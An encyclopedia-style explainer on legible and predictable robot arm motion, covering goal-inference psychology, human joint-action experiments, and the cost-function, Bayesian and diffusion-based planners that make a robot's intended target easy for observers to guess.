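# Legible and predictable robot behavior as a substitute for people's own models of the robot

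## What are legible and predictable robot behavior?

Legible and predictable robot behavior consists of movements that the robot's planning software chooses based on what it estimates an observer will conclude from them. The idea belongs to human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work and live side by side. The aim is to let people tell early what a robot is about to do, so they can step out of its way, hand it something, or start on the other half of a shared job.

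At a tea counter, a robot arm fetches the cups while a person gathers the ingredients. Two cups of different colors stand in front of the robot, each color goes with its own ingredients, and nobody has told the person which cup comes next. If the person can guess the cup from the first few centimeters of the arm's reach, the ingredients and the cup arrive at about the same time. Otherwise the person stands and waits. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) used a similar setup with four cups to compare different ways for a robot to move.

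People can predict a robot's actions better if they know how its planner works, which routes its joints favor, and what its cameras can see. This knowledge gives them a model of the robot, meaning whatever in a person's head lets them predict its next actions from what it has done so far. The engineer who built the arm has a good model, a new coworker has a very limited one, and a passer-by knows even less. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that robots entering homes and workplaces must deserve the trust of bystanders and non-experts too. Few of these people will ever study the robot, but perhaps they don't have to if its movements are easy enough to read. How far readable movement can replace a person's own model depends first on what "readable" means.

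### Two inferences in opposite directions

The psychologists Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, describe two inferences that people make when they watch each other act. In an action-to-goal inference, you see a friend loading a coffee machine and conclude that they are making coffee. In a goal-to-action inference, you know that your friend is making coffee, so you expect them to fetch water and then heat it. People alternate quickly between the two. If your friend reaches for tea bags instead, you infer that they are making tea and change what you expect them to do next.

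Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, applied this pair of inferences to robots and matched each with a property of motion. Legibility, which serves the inference from action to goal, is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the robot's goal can infer it from the robot's behavior. Predictability, which serves the inference from goal to action, is how closely the robot's behavior matches what an observer who knows its goal would expect. The person at the tea counter who is still guessing the color needs legibility. Someone who has just asked the robot for the green cup already knows where the hand is going and only needs it to get there in the way they expect.

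*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), a fuller account of the same work, defines degrees of legibility and predictability. A movement is more legible when an observer needs to see less of its beginning to settle on the correct goal. It is more predictable when it stays closer to the path the observer expected beforehand. Both properties can be written as formulas that a planner can optimize.

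Most robots optimize for neither legibility nor predictability. Their motion is functional, meaning that the planner computes it only to reach the goal without collision. A common method grows a tree of randomly sampled, collision-free arm positions until one branch reaches the goal. The resulting route won't knock over the cups, but the arm may twist and turn on the way and can seem to be heading for the wrong cup almost until the end. This hardly matters in a factory cell with nobody watching. Legible and predictable motion must also reach the goal without collision, but both add a requirement about the person watching.

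A robot's motion is legible if it makes the robot's intentions clear, and predictable if it matches what people expect. Motion can be one without the other, though roboticists had long treated legibility as a by-product of predictability. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate the difference with handwriting, where the word "legible" comes from. People write carefully for others, but in a diary they fall back on habit and use as little effort as they can. A friend who opened the diary would expect a scrawl and would be puzzled to find careful lettering, even though it is easier to read.

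In 2019, *Explicability?* argued that researchers were using "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. This pair of definitions has lasted, though. Pagliarani and colleagues still use it in 2026, and *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) applies it to robots in hallways, where people have to infer where the robot is going among the people walking there, rather than which cup on a table it is reaching for.

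### Why a direct reach can be ambiguous

A movement can be predictable without being legible. Suppose the cups are 10 centimeters apart and 60 centimeters in front of the robot's hand, and the hand moves straight toward the right-hand cup. Anyone who knew the goal would expect this, so the movement is predictable. But a quarter of the way along, the hand is only 2.5 centimeters from where it would be on a straight path to the left-hand cup. If it turned toward the left-hand cup at that point, its whole path would be only about 3 millimeters longer than a straight one. An observer who doesn't know the goal therefore has almost no evidence of which cup the hand is heading for.

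If the hand instead swings out to 10 centimeters right of the midline over the same 15 centimeters of forward progress, it adds about 3 centimeters to a trip to the right-hand cup and more than 5 to a trip to the left-hand one. The difference between the two has grown from 3 millimeters to about 2 centimeters, which gives an observer a real basis for judging which cup the robot is reaching for. However, a person who already knew the goal would find the swing a little odd.

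*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off for two adjacent targets. The straight line is efficient but leaves the target ambiguous, and curving early makes the motion more legible but less efficient. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), legible motion in practice usually looks like exaggeration toward the goal. This exaggeration doesn't have to be programmed in, since it emerged from the optimization in Dragan and Srinivasa's work.

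The conflict between legibility and predictability disappears when only one goal could explain the movement. If the cups are 60 centimeters apart, a straight reach for the right-hand one will, a quarter of the way there, already have added about 8 centimeters to any trip to the left-hand one. The expected movement therefore identifies the goal early, and bending it further gains little. The tea-counter experiment supports this. When the cups were far apart, Dragan and colleagues found no difference between legible and predictable motion in how soon people knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

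The most legible path can also be the most predictable one and still leave the robot's goal unclear. When a robot reaches for the middle cup in a row of three, a swing to either side would suggest a neighboring cup, so the straight path is the most legible one available. In a crowded scene, motion alone can't always make the goal clear.

### The principle of rational action

All this assumes that people compare goals by asking which one would make a movement less wasteful. Csibra and Gergely explain why people need some such assumption. When a person pours water from a bottle into a cup, the pouring alone doesn't show whether the goal is to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup down, or measure the water. Predicting actions from a known goal is just as hard, since a friend who wants coffee could in principle begin by planting a coffee bush in the garden. Csibra and Gergely call these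 inverse problems, because the evidence is compatible with too many answers and an observer can choose among them only by assuming something more. Human vision similarly relies on the assumption that light comes from above to judge whether a shaded surface bulges out or in.

For actions, the extra assumption is the principle of rational action: an agent will pursue its goal by the most efficient means that the situation allows. People can also infer a goal by remembering what a similar action led to before, or by imagining what goal they would have if they moved that way. But memory doesn't help with an action they have never seen, and imagining themselves in the agent's place works poorly when its body is different from theirs. Someone unfamiliar with robots has both problems when they see a robot arm. They can still reason from efficiency, which is why the principle matters so much for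 legible and predictable robot behavior.

Infants already make this assumption. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested it with habituation, in which infants watch an event until they lose interest, and the experimenter then changes something and times how long they look. In the classic version, an animated ball jumps over a barrier to reach another ball, and then the barrier is removed. Infants who saw the jump as a way to get past the barrier should now expect a straight path, and they look longer when the ball keeps jumping. In a control experiment in *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* (2025), 24 one-year-olds also looked longer when a character took a needless detour to an object than when it went straight there. The data favored the prediction that they would by a factor of more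 than 300.

Efficiency depends on more than distance. In their chapter *Teleological understanding of actions*, Csibra and Gergely report that infants also consider the number of steps in an action, and may judge a longer route better if the shorter one means squeezing through a narrow gap. An observer can judge efficiency from the goal, the obstacles and the available routes, without thinking about the agent's mind. Csibra and Gergely think that even adults mostly do this, and turn to beliefs and desires only when they suspect that the agent has the facts wrong. A person can therefore apply the principle to a robot without deciding whether it has beliefs.

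Infants attribute goals to some machines. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, found that infants of that age would attribute a goal even to a moving box if it varied its approach slightly from one time to the next. An arm that repeats exactly the same path would lack that cue. Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Infants’ Prediction of Humanoid Robot’s Goal-Directed Action*, tracked the eyes of 17-month-olds as they watched videos of either a woman or a humanoid robot reaching for a toy. On average, the infants looked at the toy 0.73 seconds before the hand reached it, whether the hand was the woman's or the robot's, although Manzi and colleagues had expected them to predict the woman's action better.

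That study had only 30 infants, and its robot had a face and two arms. The evidence for bare mechanical arms, which Manzi and colleagues also review, is weaker. Ten-month-olds did not anticipate where such an arm was going, 12-month-olds did if it gave signs of acting on its own, and in one recent study the ability appeared only at 18 months. These studies are a poor basis for predicting how well an adult will follow an industrial arm. They do show that people need no technical training to expect efficient movement, and that they expect it from agents other than humans.

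Expecting an agent to act efficiently can also mislead observers who know too little about the agent or its surroundings, because they will work out the wrong "most efficient" action. According to the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants of 6 to 8 months were less surprised by an arm that snaked impossibly around an obstacle than by one that moved objects out of the way for no reason. They expected efficient action but knew little about what an arm can do. Adults know about human arms, but many know as little about a robot's joints as those infants knew about human ones.

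### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that readable behavior spares us from having to understand a robot could mean any of three things.

If Csibra and Gergely are right, people can't infer an agent's goal from its movement without some further assumption about the agent. This contradicts the strong claim, taken literally, that a person needs no model of the robot because its movement alone reveals the goal. The person at the tea counter must also know that the robot is there to fetch cups, and which cups it might fetch. Otherwise they couldn't tell what a swing to the right meant.

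The middle claim is that the person needs only the ordinary assumption that the robot pursues a goal efficiently. People already assume this of a colleague, or of an animated ball, so a newcomer would be able to work with the robot on the first day. The newcomer would only have to compare the cups, without realizing that the robot is exaggerating on purpose. The person has less to know, but the robot must correctly estimate what this observer regards as efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa represent that expectation as a cost, such as the length of the path, which the observer supposes the robot to keep low. Pagliarani and colleagues call the usual assumption that observer and robot share one such cost "convenient but restrictive", and they point out that an observer can have expectations about the robot without reproducing its calculations. Not having to reproduce them is easier for the person,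 but it leaves the robot's designers less certain about what the person expects.

The weak claim is that the person needs the same model as before but can use it with less time and effort. A worker might still have to know that the arm cannot bend a certain way, or that it sometimes backs off and tries a grasp again, but legible motion would help them reach the right answer sooner. That would still be useful at a busy counter. This claim is the easiest of the three to support because it only requires timing people's guesses. But the middle claim also predicts faster guesses, so timing alone cannot distinguish the two. That requires testing how well people guess when they know nothing about the robot, and how well they do when it moves in a way that ordinary efficiency does not explain.

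## Why might it be enough for only the robot to model the other side?

A newcomer at the tea counter sees the arm swing wide to the right and works out which cup would make that swing least wasteful. The robot's planner has already predicted this inference for several possible movements and chosen the one that should lead the newcomer to the correct cup soonest. This requires an observer model, the robot's model of how a person draws conclusions from its actions. The newcomer needs no matching model of the planner, so this arrangement is called one-sided modeling. If it is enough for coordination, the newcomer needs only the ordinary assumption that the robot pursues a goal efficiently.

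### Where the reasoning can stop

The person and the robot could keep reasoning about each other for many more steps. A person infers a goal from a movement. A robot that predicts this inference bends its path to make the correct goal easier to guess. A person who knows this can treat the bend as a deliberate signal and can also draw conclusions from its absence. A robot that expects such a person might then move differently again. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes this as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs, in which each side needs a belief about the other's belief about its own belief. The limit of this hierarchy is common knowledge, where both sides know something, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

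For fetching cups, it may be enough for the robot to model the rule a person uses to interpret its movements. If the person judges movements by their efficiency, however the planner chooses them, the planner can treat that rule as fixed, like the position of the cups. It can then work out what the person would conclude from each movement and pick the best one. It doesn't need to revise that choice, because the person's rule doesn't change in response.

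People, too, seem able to work together with little modeling of each other. *Joint Action* (Vesper, Abramova and colleagues, 2017) reviews a minimal account of shared action in which each partner needs to have in mind the joint goal and that they will reach it with someone else. Neither needs beliefs about the other's beliefs, which may be why young children can act jointly. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) presents a theory of how people signal through movement, such as a volleyball player who exaggerates a pass so that teammates can tell where the ball is going. The theory does not require the teammates to realize that the player meant to communicate.

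### What both sides still have to share

One-sided modeling does away with beliefs about beliefs, but the person and the robot must still agree on some things. The candidate goals, which the robot's planner assumes the person considers possible, must roughly match those the person actually considers. Pezzulo and colleagues simulated a performer who could act to the left, the center or the right. Making a leftward action distinct from a central one took a larger and longer deviation than making it distinct from a rightward one. A performer who considered only the rightward alternative would therefore stop signaling too early if the observer also considered the central one. A robot that planned for only two cups would make the same mistake if the person could see a third.

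They also need a rough common idea of efficient movement, which the planner represents as a cost function (C), such as path length. The person only has to find the swing more wasteful for one cup than for another, without agreeing exactly with the planner. Pezzulo and colleagues assume that both partners have the same internal models of the possible actions, which is reasonable for two people with similar bodies but much less so for a person and a robot arm.

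Finally, the person must believe that the robot has a goal at all. The usual formula for inferring the goal compares only the candidate goals with one another, so it ranks one of them highest however bizarre the movement. People can also conclude that the robot is pursuing none of them, and they became more likely to believe this when Dragan and Srinivasa showed them increasingly inefficient movements.

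### Three cups and three movements

A small calculation shows how much the next step of reasoning could add. Three cups stand in a row, 10 centimeters apart and 60 centimeters in front of the robot, whose hand starts opposite the middle one. After moving 15 centimeters forward, the hand has either gone straight ahead, leaned 2.5 centimeters to the left or right, or swung 10 centimeters to the left or right. The slight lean is the direct line to the outer cup on that side.

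A person who takes the movement at face value compares how much longer it makes the trip to each cup than the shortest possible trip. In Dragan and Srinivasa's model, a goal loses probability exponentially as this extra cost grows:

P(cup | movement) ∝ exp(−β × extra length)

Here β is the rationality coefficient from *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which sets how strongly an observer expects efficient behavior. Suppose the person starts out thinking the three cups are equally likely. If β is zero, they remain equally likely whatever movement the robot makes. Now suppose β is 1 per centimeter. The lean to the right adds nothing to a trip to the right-hand cup, 0.28 centimeters to the middle one and 1.08 centimeters to the left-hand one. The formula turns these distances into weights of 1, 0.76 and 0.34, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities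 of 48, 36 and 16 percent.

A person who expects exaggeration imagines a robot that wants a face-value observer to guess correctly. Suppose this robot chooses each of the five movements with a probability proportional to the square of the confidence it would give that observer in the correct cup. Squaring represents a fairly strong preference for revealing movements. If its goal were the right-hand cup, the robot would swing wide 68 percent of the time and take the direct line only 21 percent of the time. If its goal were the middle cup, it would lean to the right 29 percent of the time. A person who reasons this way and sees a slight lean should therefore favor the middle cup.

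| Movement so far | Taken at face value: left / middle / right | Expecting exaggeration: left / middle / right |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 30% / 40% / 30% | 16% / 67% / 16% |
| Slight lean to the right | 16% / 36% / 48% | 5% / 56% / 40% |
| Wide swing to the right | 1% / 13% / 86% | under 1% / 5% / 95% |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 100.)

A robot reaching for the right-hand cup can swing wide instead of leaning, which raises the confidence of an observer who takes its movements at face value from 48 to 86 percent. If the observer also expects the swing, their confidence rises to 95 percent, so the robot's reasoning alone brings most of the gain. With the middle cup, the gain comes from the observer's reasoning. The robot can do no better than go straight ahead, which leaves a face-value observer only 40 percent sure. An observer who expects exaggeration is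 67 percent sure, because a robot that wanted one of the outer cups would probably have leaned or swung toward it.

The same expectation misleads when the robot does not exaggerate. When an ordinary arm leans 2.5 centimeters on its way to the right-hand cup, the face-value observer correctly favors that cup. The more sophisticated observer favors the middle one, reasoning that a robot heading right would have made it more obvious. The person's idea of how strongly the robot exaggerates also matters. Without the squaring, a slight lean leaves the middle and right-hand cups about even at 43 percent each, and a wide swing gives 83 percent for the right-hand cup, slightly less than at face value. A person therefore has to know something about how this particular robot plans to gain from the extra step, which readable movement was supposed to make unnecessary.

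### What people do when only one of them knows the target

People exaggerate their movements for each other without being told to. Sacheli, Tidoni and colleagues (2013), in *Kinematics fingerprints of leader and follower role-taking during cooperative joint actions*, seated seven pairs of people face to face, each person with a bottle-shaped object that was narrow at the top and wide at the bottom. The partners had to grasp their objects at the same moment, without talking, and earned money for doing it well. On each trial, one partner heard a tone that meant "top" or "bottom". The other heard only the word "same" or "opposite" and had to work out the target from the first partner's hand. Nobody told the pairs that one of them was leading.

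The informed partners lifted their wrists higher on the way to the top and kept them lower on the way to the bottom than they did when following. They also reached their top speed earlier, which gave the other person more time to tell the two movements apart, and their grip varied less from trial to trial. On average, the partners touched their objects 103 milliseconds apart when both grasped the same part and 112 milliseconds apart when they grasped opposite parts, a difference that could easily be chance. When followers had to grasp the bottom while the leader reached for the top, their own wrists tended to rise too, and the more they rose, the worse the pair's timing was.

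Leaders in this experiment clearly took their followers into account. It is harder to tell what the followers were thinking. Because partners swapped roles from block to block, followers had to interpret exaggerated movements that they had made themselves as leaders, and they may well have expected their partners to make them too.

In *Strategic communication and behavioral coupling in asymmetric joint action*, Vesper and Richardson (2014) studied a situation closer to the newcomer's. In their tapping task, leaders who knew the targets raised their hands higher than necessary, and higher still for more distant targets. They did this only when the follower could see the whole movement, so it was not just a reaching habit. In a second experiment, the exaggeration made the target easier for independent observers to predict, so a person can evidently benefit from such movement without having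 been the leader's partner.

People who exaggerate their movements for a partner can also end up using a code the partner doesn't know. In *Space-time mapping relationships in sensorimotor communication during asymmetric joint action* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2024), 65 people pressed one of four keys, first alone and then to tell a partner in another room which key to press. The partner did not exist, but could supposedly hear the keys. Compared with working alone, people held the target key down longer, took more time over the movement and lifted their hands higher. The extra height could not have helped a partner who only heard the keys, so some of the change may come with slower, more deliberate movement. When the keys lay at equal distances in different directions, people tended to hold them longer in the order upper left, upper right, lower left, lower right. Efficiency does not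 explain that order. A partner would have to recognize the timing as a message and then guess the code.

When both partners know the target, they no longer need to make their movements legible, and they make themselves predictable instead. In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), people varied the timing of their key presses less when they had to coordinate with a partner than when they did the task individually, and less variation was associated with better coordination. This association disappeared when two people worked side by side without trying to coordinate.

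*Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2013) extended this to longer movements. The researchers asked 24 students, in pairs, to move two cursors so that both reached a target at the same time. With a screen between them, the students moved faster and more regularly than when they could see each other, and their arrivals were just as well matched. The researchers then compared one partner's arrival times with the other's from different trials. This mixing worsened the match less for pairs who had worked behind the screen, which suggests that they had relied more on being regular, which requires very little modeling by either partner, than on following each other's movements.

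Pezzulo and colleagues explain signaling as a trade-off in which the performer accepts some extra effort or awkwardness because the pair does better if the watcher recognizes the action. In their formula, the performer weighs how far the signaling movement departs from the usual one against an estimate of whether the watcher would identify it correctly. In simulation, the movement departs from the usual path early on, where two actions would otherwise look alike, and returns to it by the end. The theory fitted human data from a bottle-grasping task like Sacheli's best if the amount of signaling changed during the reach. Leaders may ease off once the follower's hand movement shows that the follower has understood, which a robot that fixes its whole path in advance cannot do.

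Leaders also seem to rely more on memory than followers do. In *Interactional leader-follower sensorimotor communication strategies during repetitive joint actions*, Candidi, Curioni and colleagues (2015) found that leaders adjusted their signals based on how earlier rounds had gone, and that this signaling improved the pair's later performance. Followers' imitation depended more on the leader's hand movements at that moment. This division of labor resembles one-sided modeling, although imitating a movement is not the same as inferring its goal.

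### Showing, doing and allowing for each other

Someone who fetches a green cup for their own tea moves differently from someone who is showing a colleague which cup to use. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people systematically changed their behavior when they were teaching a task instead of just performing it. The changes matched a model in which the teacher chooses actions based on what a learner will conclude from them. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that infer what someone wants from what they do, also learned better from the teaching, even though these algorithms take behavior at face value and assume that the person is simply pursuing a goal.

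However, observers who take actions at face value miss part of what a teacher can convey. If someone lifts the green cup, puts it down and lifts it again, an observer who expects efficient action sees only wasted effort. In a later paper on communicative demonstration, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that pauses, repetitions and exaggerations take on special meaning when both people understand that the actor intends to convey something.

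In 2017 Fisac and colleagues analyzed the case where both sides allow for the other's reasoning. They reversed the usual roles, so the person has the goal and the robot must infer it. The person is pedagogic, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot is pragmatic, interpreting those actions with this in mind. The infinite hierarchy of reasoning about each other's reasoning ends at a fixed point, where another round would change neither how the person acts nor how the robot interprets those actions.

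In the simulated kitchen, soup needs tomatoes and bread, while salad also needs spinach. The person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that they want salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that takes actions at face value never finds the right recipe. The pragmatic robot concludes that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew that the robot was unsure would have added the spinach. The person acts the same way with both robots. As with the middle cup, the observer can learn from what the other side did not do because it reasons one step further.

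With four recipes, a robot and a simulated person that took each other's reasoning into account succeeded 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent when neither did. These results used a rationality coefficient of 5, which describes how reliably the simulated person chose the best action. At a coefficient of 1, the person acted so erratically that success fell to 29 and 24 percent, respectively. No real people took part. The comparison measures the combined benefit of both sides taking the other's reasoning into account, so it doesn't show how well the pair would have done if only one side had.

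When a robot and a person each reason about the other, they also have to settle on the same convention, a difficulty that one-sided modeling avoids. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Blue for blue is the obvious convention, but blue for red would work just as well if both sides expected it. A robot and a person who reasoned only about each other could likewise agree that a swing to the left means the right-hand cup. This can't happen if the person takes the robot's motion at face value. Such a person expects the robot to move efficiently, and so reads a swing to the right as a reach for the right-hand cup, even on first meeting the robot.

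None of these studies shows that people stop at the first step. The partner who knows the target plainly goes beyond it. For the partner who doesn't, the experiments show that taking movement at face value is enough to benefit, but not that people do only that. Someone who exaggerates for colleagues all day could easily come to expect the same of a robot, especially after a morning of watching it swing wide. The expectation would help as long as the robot kept exaggerating. If the robot then reached directly for the right-hand cup, perhaps because a kettle blocked the wider path, the experienced coworker might think it was reaching for the middle cup and get the wrong ingredients ready, while someone on their first day guessed correctly.

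## How does a robot choose a movement whose goal people will guess early?

The planner has to predict which goal the newcomer would guess at each moment of the reach, then search for a path that makes the guess correct as early as possible. Dragan and Srinivasa derive both steps from the cost function C, and planners published in 2026 still use their formulas.

### From costs to guesses

C gives every path a number, and a lower number means the observer would find the path more efficient. It doesn't measure the energy the motors use. Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement, instead of path length. This sum is smallest for a straight line at constant speed. In principle, C can also cover the robot's elbow or gaze, if people have expectations about those.

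An observer who knows the goal expects the cheapest path to it, but a path that strays by a finger's width wouldn't astonish them. The model therefore lets expectation fall off exponentially with cost:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−β × C(path))

The rationality coefficient β sets how much each extra unit of cost lowers the expectation. The exponential comes from maximum entropy, the principle of choosing the distribution with the fewest assumptions beyond a preference for low cost. The predictability score is exp(−C), so it lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out β is the same as setting it to 1, so the units of C determine how quickly the score falls as cost rises.

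For an observer who does not know the goal, Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely each goal seemed before the robot moved. With no other information, all goals get the same prior. If people think the robot can't lift the heavy kettle, the kettle gets a lower prior.

The middle term is harder. Strictly, the planner would have to consider every path the robot might take to that goal and work out what share of the total expectation belongs to paths that begin with the observed movement. There are infinitely many such paths. Dragan and Srinivasa use Laplace's method, which lets the cheapest path stand in for all the others. This is safe when C is quadratic, like their squared speed, and rougher for path length. The result is

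P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−β × [C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)])

where S is the start, Q is where the hand is now, and V_G is the cost of the cheapest path from a given point to goal G. The bracket holds the extra cost of reaching G by way of Q, as in the calculation for the three cups.

The cost of the path so far, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The guess therefore depends on where the hand is, not on how it got there. *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition* (2020) describes a similar formula by Masters and Sardiña that uses only the first and last observations. Ignoring the path between them shortens the calculation. It also means that if an arm moves toward the wrong cup and comes back, the detour has no effect on the modeled observer's guess once the arm is back, though it would probably still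 affect a real person's guess.

### A worked example

Let the hand start at (0, 0), with the true goal at (1, 4) and a rival goal at (−1, 4). The cost is path length, the priors are equal, and β is 5.

On the straight path the hand passes through (0.25, 1). From there it is 3.09 units from the true goal and 3.25 from the rival. Both goals were equally far from the start, so only the difference of 0.158 matters:

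P(true goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.158)) ≈ 0.69

Suppose the hand goes to (1, 1) first and then straight up to the goal. At (1, 1) it is 3 units from the true goal and 3.61 from the rival. The difference has grown to 0.606 and the probability to about 0.95. The whole path is 4.41 units long instead of 4.12, or about 7 percent longer.

Part of that gain comes from comparing the two paths at the same height, since the hand has traveled further along the bent path to reach (1, 1). After equal distances, the value for the bent path is still much higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.69. Other detours at the same height give the following values.

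| Path goes straight to | Probability of the true goal there | Extra length of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 1), on the direct line | 0.69 | none |
| (0.35, 1) | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| (0.6, 1) | 0.87 | 1.7% |
| (1, 1) | 0.95 | 7% |
| (2, 1) | over 0.99 | 31% |

The probabilities depend heavily on β, which is set to 5 here only for illustration. With β = 1, the straight path gives 0.54 and the bent path 0.65. The bent path is still clearer, but a planner that used the probabilities for β = 5 would greatly overestimate how sure a person best described by β = 1 was. Without a measured β, the formula is better for judging which of two paths is clearer than for predicting how confident people will be.

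### Scoring a whole path

A path that is clear at one moment may be ambiguous at another, so the legibility score averages the true goal's probability over the whole movement and gives early moments more weight:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, for example with f(t) = T − t

T is the duration of the movement. The first instant counts fully, the halfway point counts half, and the last instant counts for nothing, because by then the hand has arrived and everyone knows the goal. At constant speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.74 and the path through (1, 1) about 0.86. Designers can choose a different f to make the exaggeration come earlier or later in the movement.

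### Improving the path in small steps

To find a high-scoring path, the planner in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) starts with the most predictable one, represented as a chain of waypoints. For each waypoint, it calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small shift would raise the score fastest. It then moves each waypoint slightly that way and spreads the change along the chain to keep the path smooth. It repeats this process, sometimes thousands of times.

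With two goals and equal priors, the push on a waypoint is proportional to

f(t) × P × (1 − P) × (gradient of V_rival − gradient of V_true)

where P is the true goal's probability at that point. The product P × (1 − P) is largest when the observer is undecided, so the path changes most where it is both early and ambiguous. The last factor gives the direction. At (0.25, 1) in the example it points almost exactly to the right. If the cost is squared speed, it points from the rival goal toward the true one everywhere along the path. The path must still end at the goal, so it swings out early and comes back.

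That swing is the exaggeration that animators use on purpose. Here it comes from the score alone, because a small sideways shift from the shortest path barely lengthens it but helps to separate the goals. In the table, moving the waypoint 0.1 units to the right lengthens the path by about a tenth of a percent and raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.75.

An unexpected movement can make the robot's goal clearer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a path can raise the true goal's probability either by being more expected for that goal or by being less expected for all the others. The bent path does the second. Going through (1, 1) is only 23 percent as expected as going directly if the robot is heading for the true goal, and about 1 percent as expected if it is heading for the rival. The true goal therefore explains the movement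 roughly twenty times better, even though the movement is surprising for both goals.

The score gives the planner no stopping point. In the two-goal case with squared speed, the push weakens as the path swings wider but never reaches zero, so enough rounds would produce an arbitrarily wide detour. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore add a trust region, a cap on the cost.

The method also works for a whole arm. If the planner scores movements by squared speed, V_G has a simple formula, and the planner can adjust all seven joints of an arm in real time. In Dragan and Srinivasa's test, the arm's hand swung out much like the point in the flat example. But they warn that they don't know what people expect when so many joints move at once. If all the joints turn steadily, the hand can follow a curve that looks strange to a person, especially if the arm is unlike a human one.

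### What changes with the scene

As at the tea counter, the robot needs to exaggerate its movement more when the goals are close together. A quarter of the way along the straight path, the probability is 0.55 when the goals are 1 unit apart, 0.69 when they are 2 units apart and 0.94 when they are 4 units apart.

Dragan and Srinivasa found that a shorter reach needs more exaggeration, since the robot could still switch to the other goal with little extra movement. Halving every distance in the example lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.60. If the goals instead stay 2 units apart and only move closer, to a height of 2, the direct reach becomes clearer, with a probability of 0.80, because the two directions differ more.

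If a third goal stands between the two and the robot is heading for it, the pushes from the goals on either side cancel and the path stays straight, as with the middle cup. With goals at (−1, 4), (0, 4) and (1, 4), the middle one has a probability of 0.38 a quarter of the way along the path and only 0.68 three quarters of the way along.

Obstacles change what people expect, so C should account for them. Dragan and Srinivasa add a penalty for coming too close to them. In their example, the most legible path passes closer to an obstacle than the expected one does, because an observer assumes that a robot goes near an obstacle only if it has a reason to, such as reaching a goal on that side. A designer who cares about safety may not like a planner that uses near misses to signal the goal. V_G also takes a lot of computation when there are obstacles, since there is no longer a simple formula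 for the path to each goal that minimizes C.

Gradient steps can also stop at a local optimum, a path that no small change improves even though a very different path would score higher. If the first path passes to the left of a kettle, small steps may never move it to the right. Dragan and Srinivasa got different results from different starting paths and show that this can happen even without obstacles. Starting from the most predictable path is convenient but doesn't prevent this problem. One remedy, from Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), is to learn from earlier tasks which starting paths tend to lead to good results.

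Yammanuru and colleagues keep the 2013 score and the squared-speed cost but replace the gradient with STOMP, a method that tries out random variations of the path. Their planner has to find a path that is clear to some observers and misleading to others, when each observer sees only part of it. They needed STOMP because the combined score for this task has no usable gradient. STOMP is also less likely to get stuck in a local optimum.

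### Choosing one action at a time

These methods plan the whole path before the robot moves, so they don't work when a person is steering the arm at the same time. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Someone with a motor impairment moves a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. The user knows the goal but can't tell whether the robot has inferred it correctly, so the robot moves in a way that reveals its guess.

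At each moment it compares possible actions by

L(action) = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most confusable other goal)

The probabilities again fall exponentially, with an explicit β, as an action makes less progress toward a goal or takes more effort. Thirty times a second, the robot evaluates a range of directions around the direct one and picks the action with the highest sum of λ × L and closeness to the goal, where λ is the weight on legibility. This method needs no gradient or complete path, but a series of individually clear steps may not add up to the clearest possible movement.

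Liu and colleagues tested this planner in a simulation with two targets in almost the same direction. At the halfway point, 20 participants had to say which target the robot had inferred. They were right in 54 of 100 trials when λ was 0, which is close to chance, in 96 when it was 5, and in 99 when it was 10. Another 15 people used a real arm. In that study, the researchers collected ratings and measured joystick effort but did not interrupt the movement to ask about the goal.

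### Learning legible motion from examples

Other recent work replaces the cost function and the gradient steps with a diffusion model trained on example movements. This is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from recordings. It produces a new movement by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. If the examples include several ways of reaching the same cup, the movements it generates will too. The difficulty is getting the model to produce the clearest one.

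*Legibility Diffuser* (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) does this during the clean-up. At each step the network estimates the noise three times, once for the true goal, once for the rival and once for no particular goal. The program then exaggerates the first estimate and subtracts mostly the second. This favors movements that were common among the examples for the true goal and rare among those for the rival. The steering has to weaken as the arm approaches the goal, because when it stayed strong, the arm often moved into positions missing from the training examples and couldn't recover.

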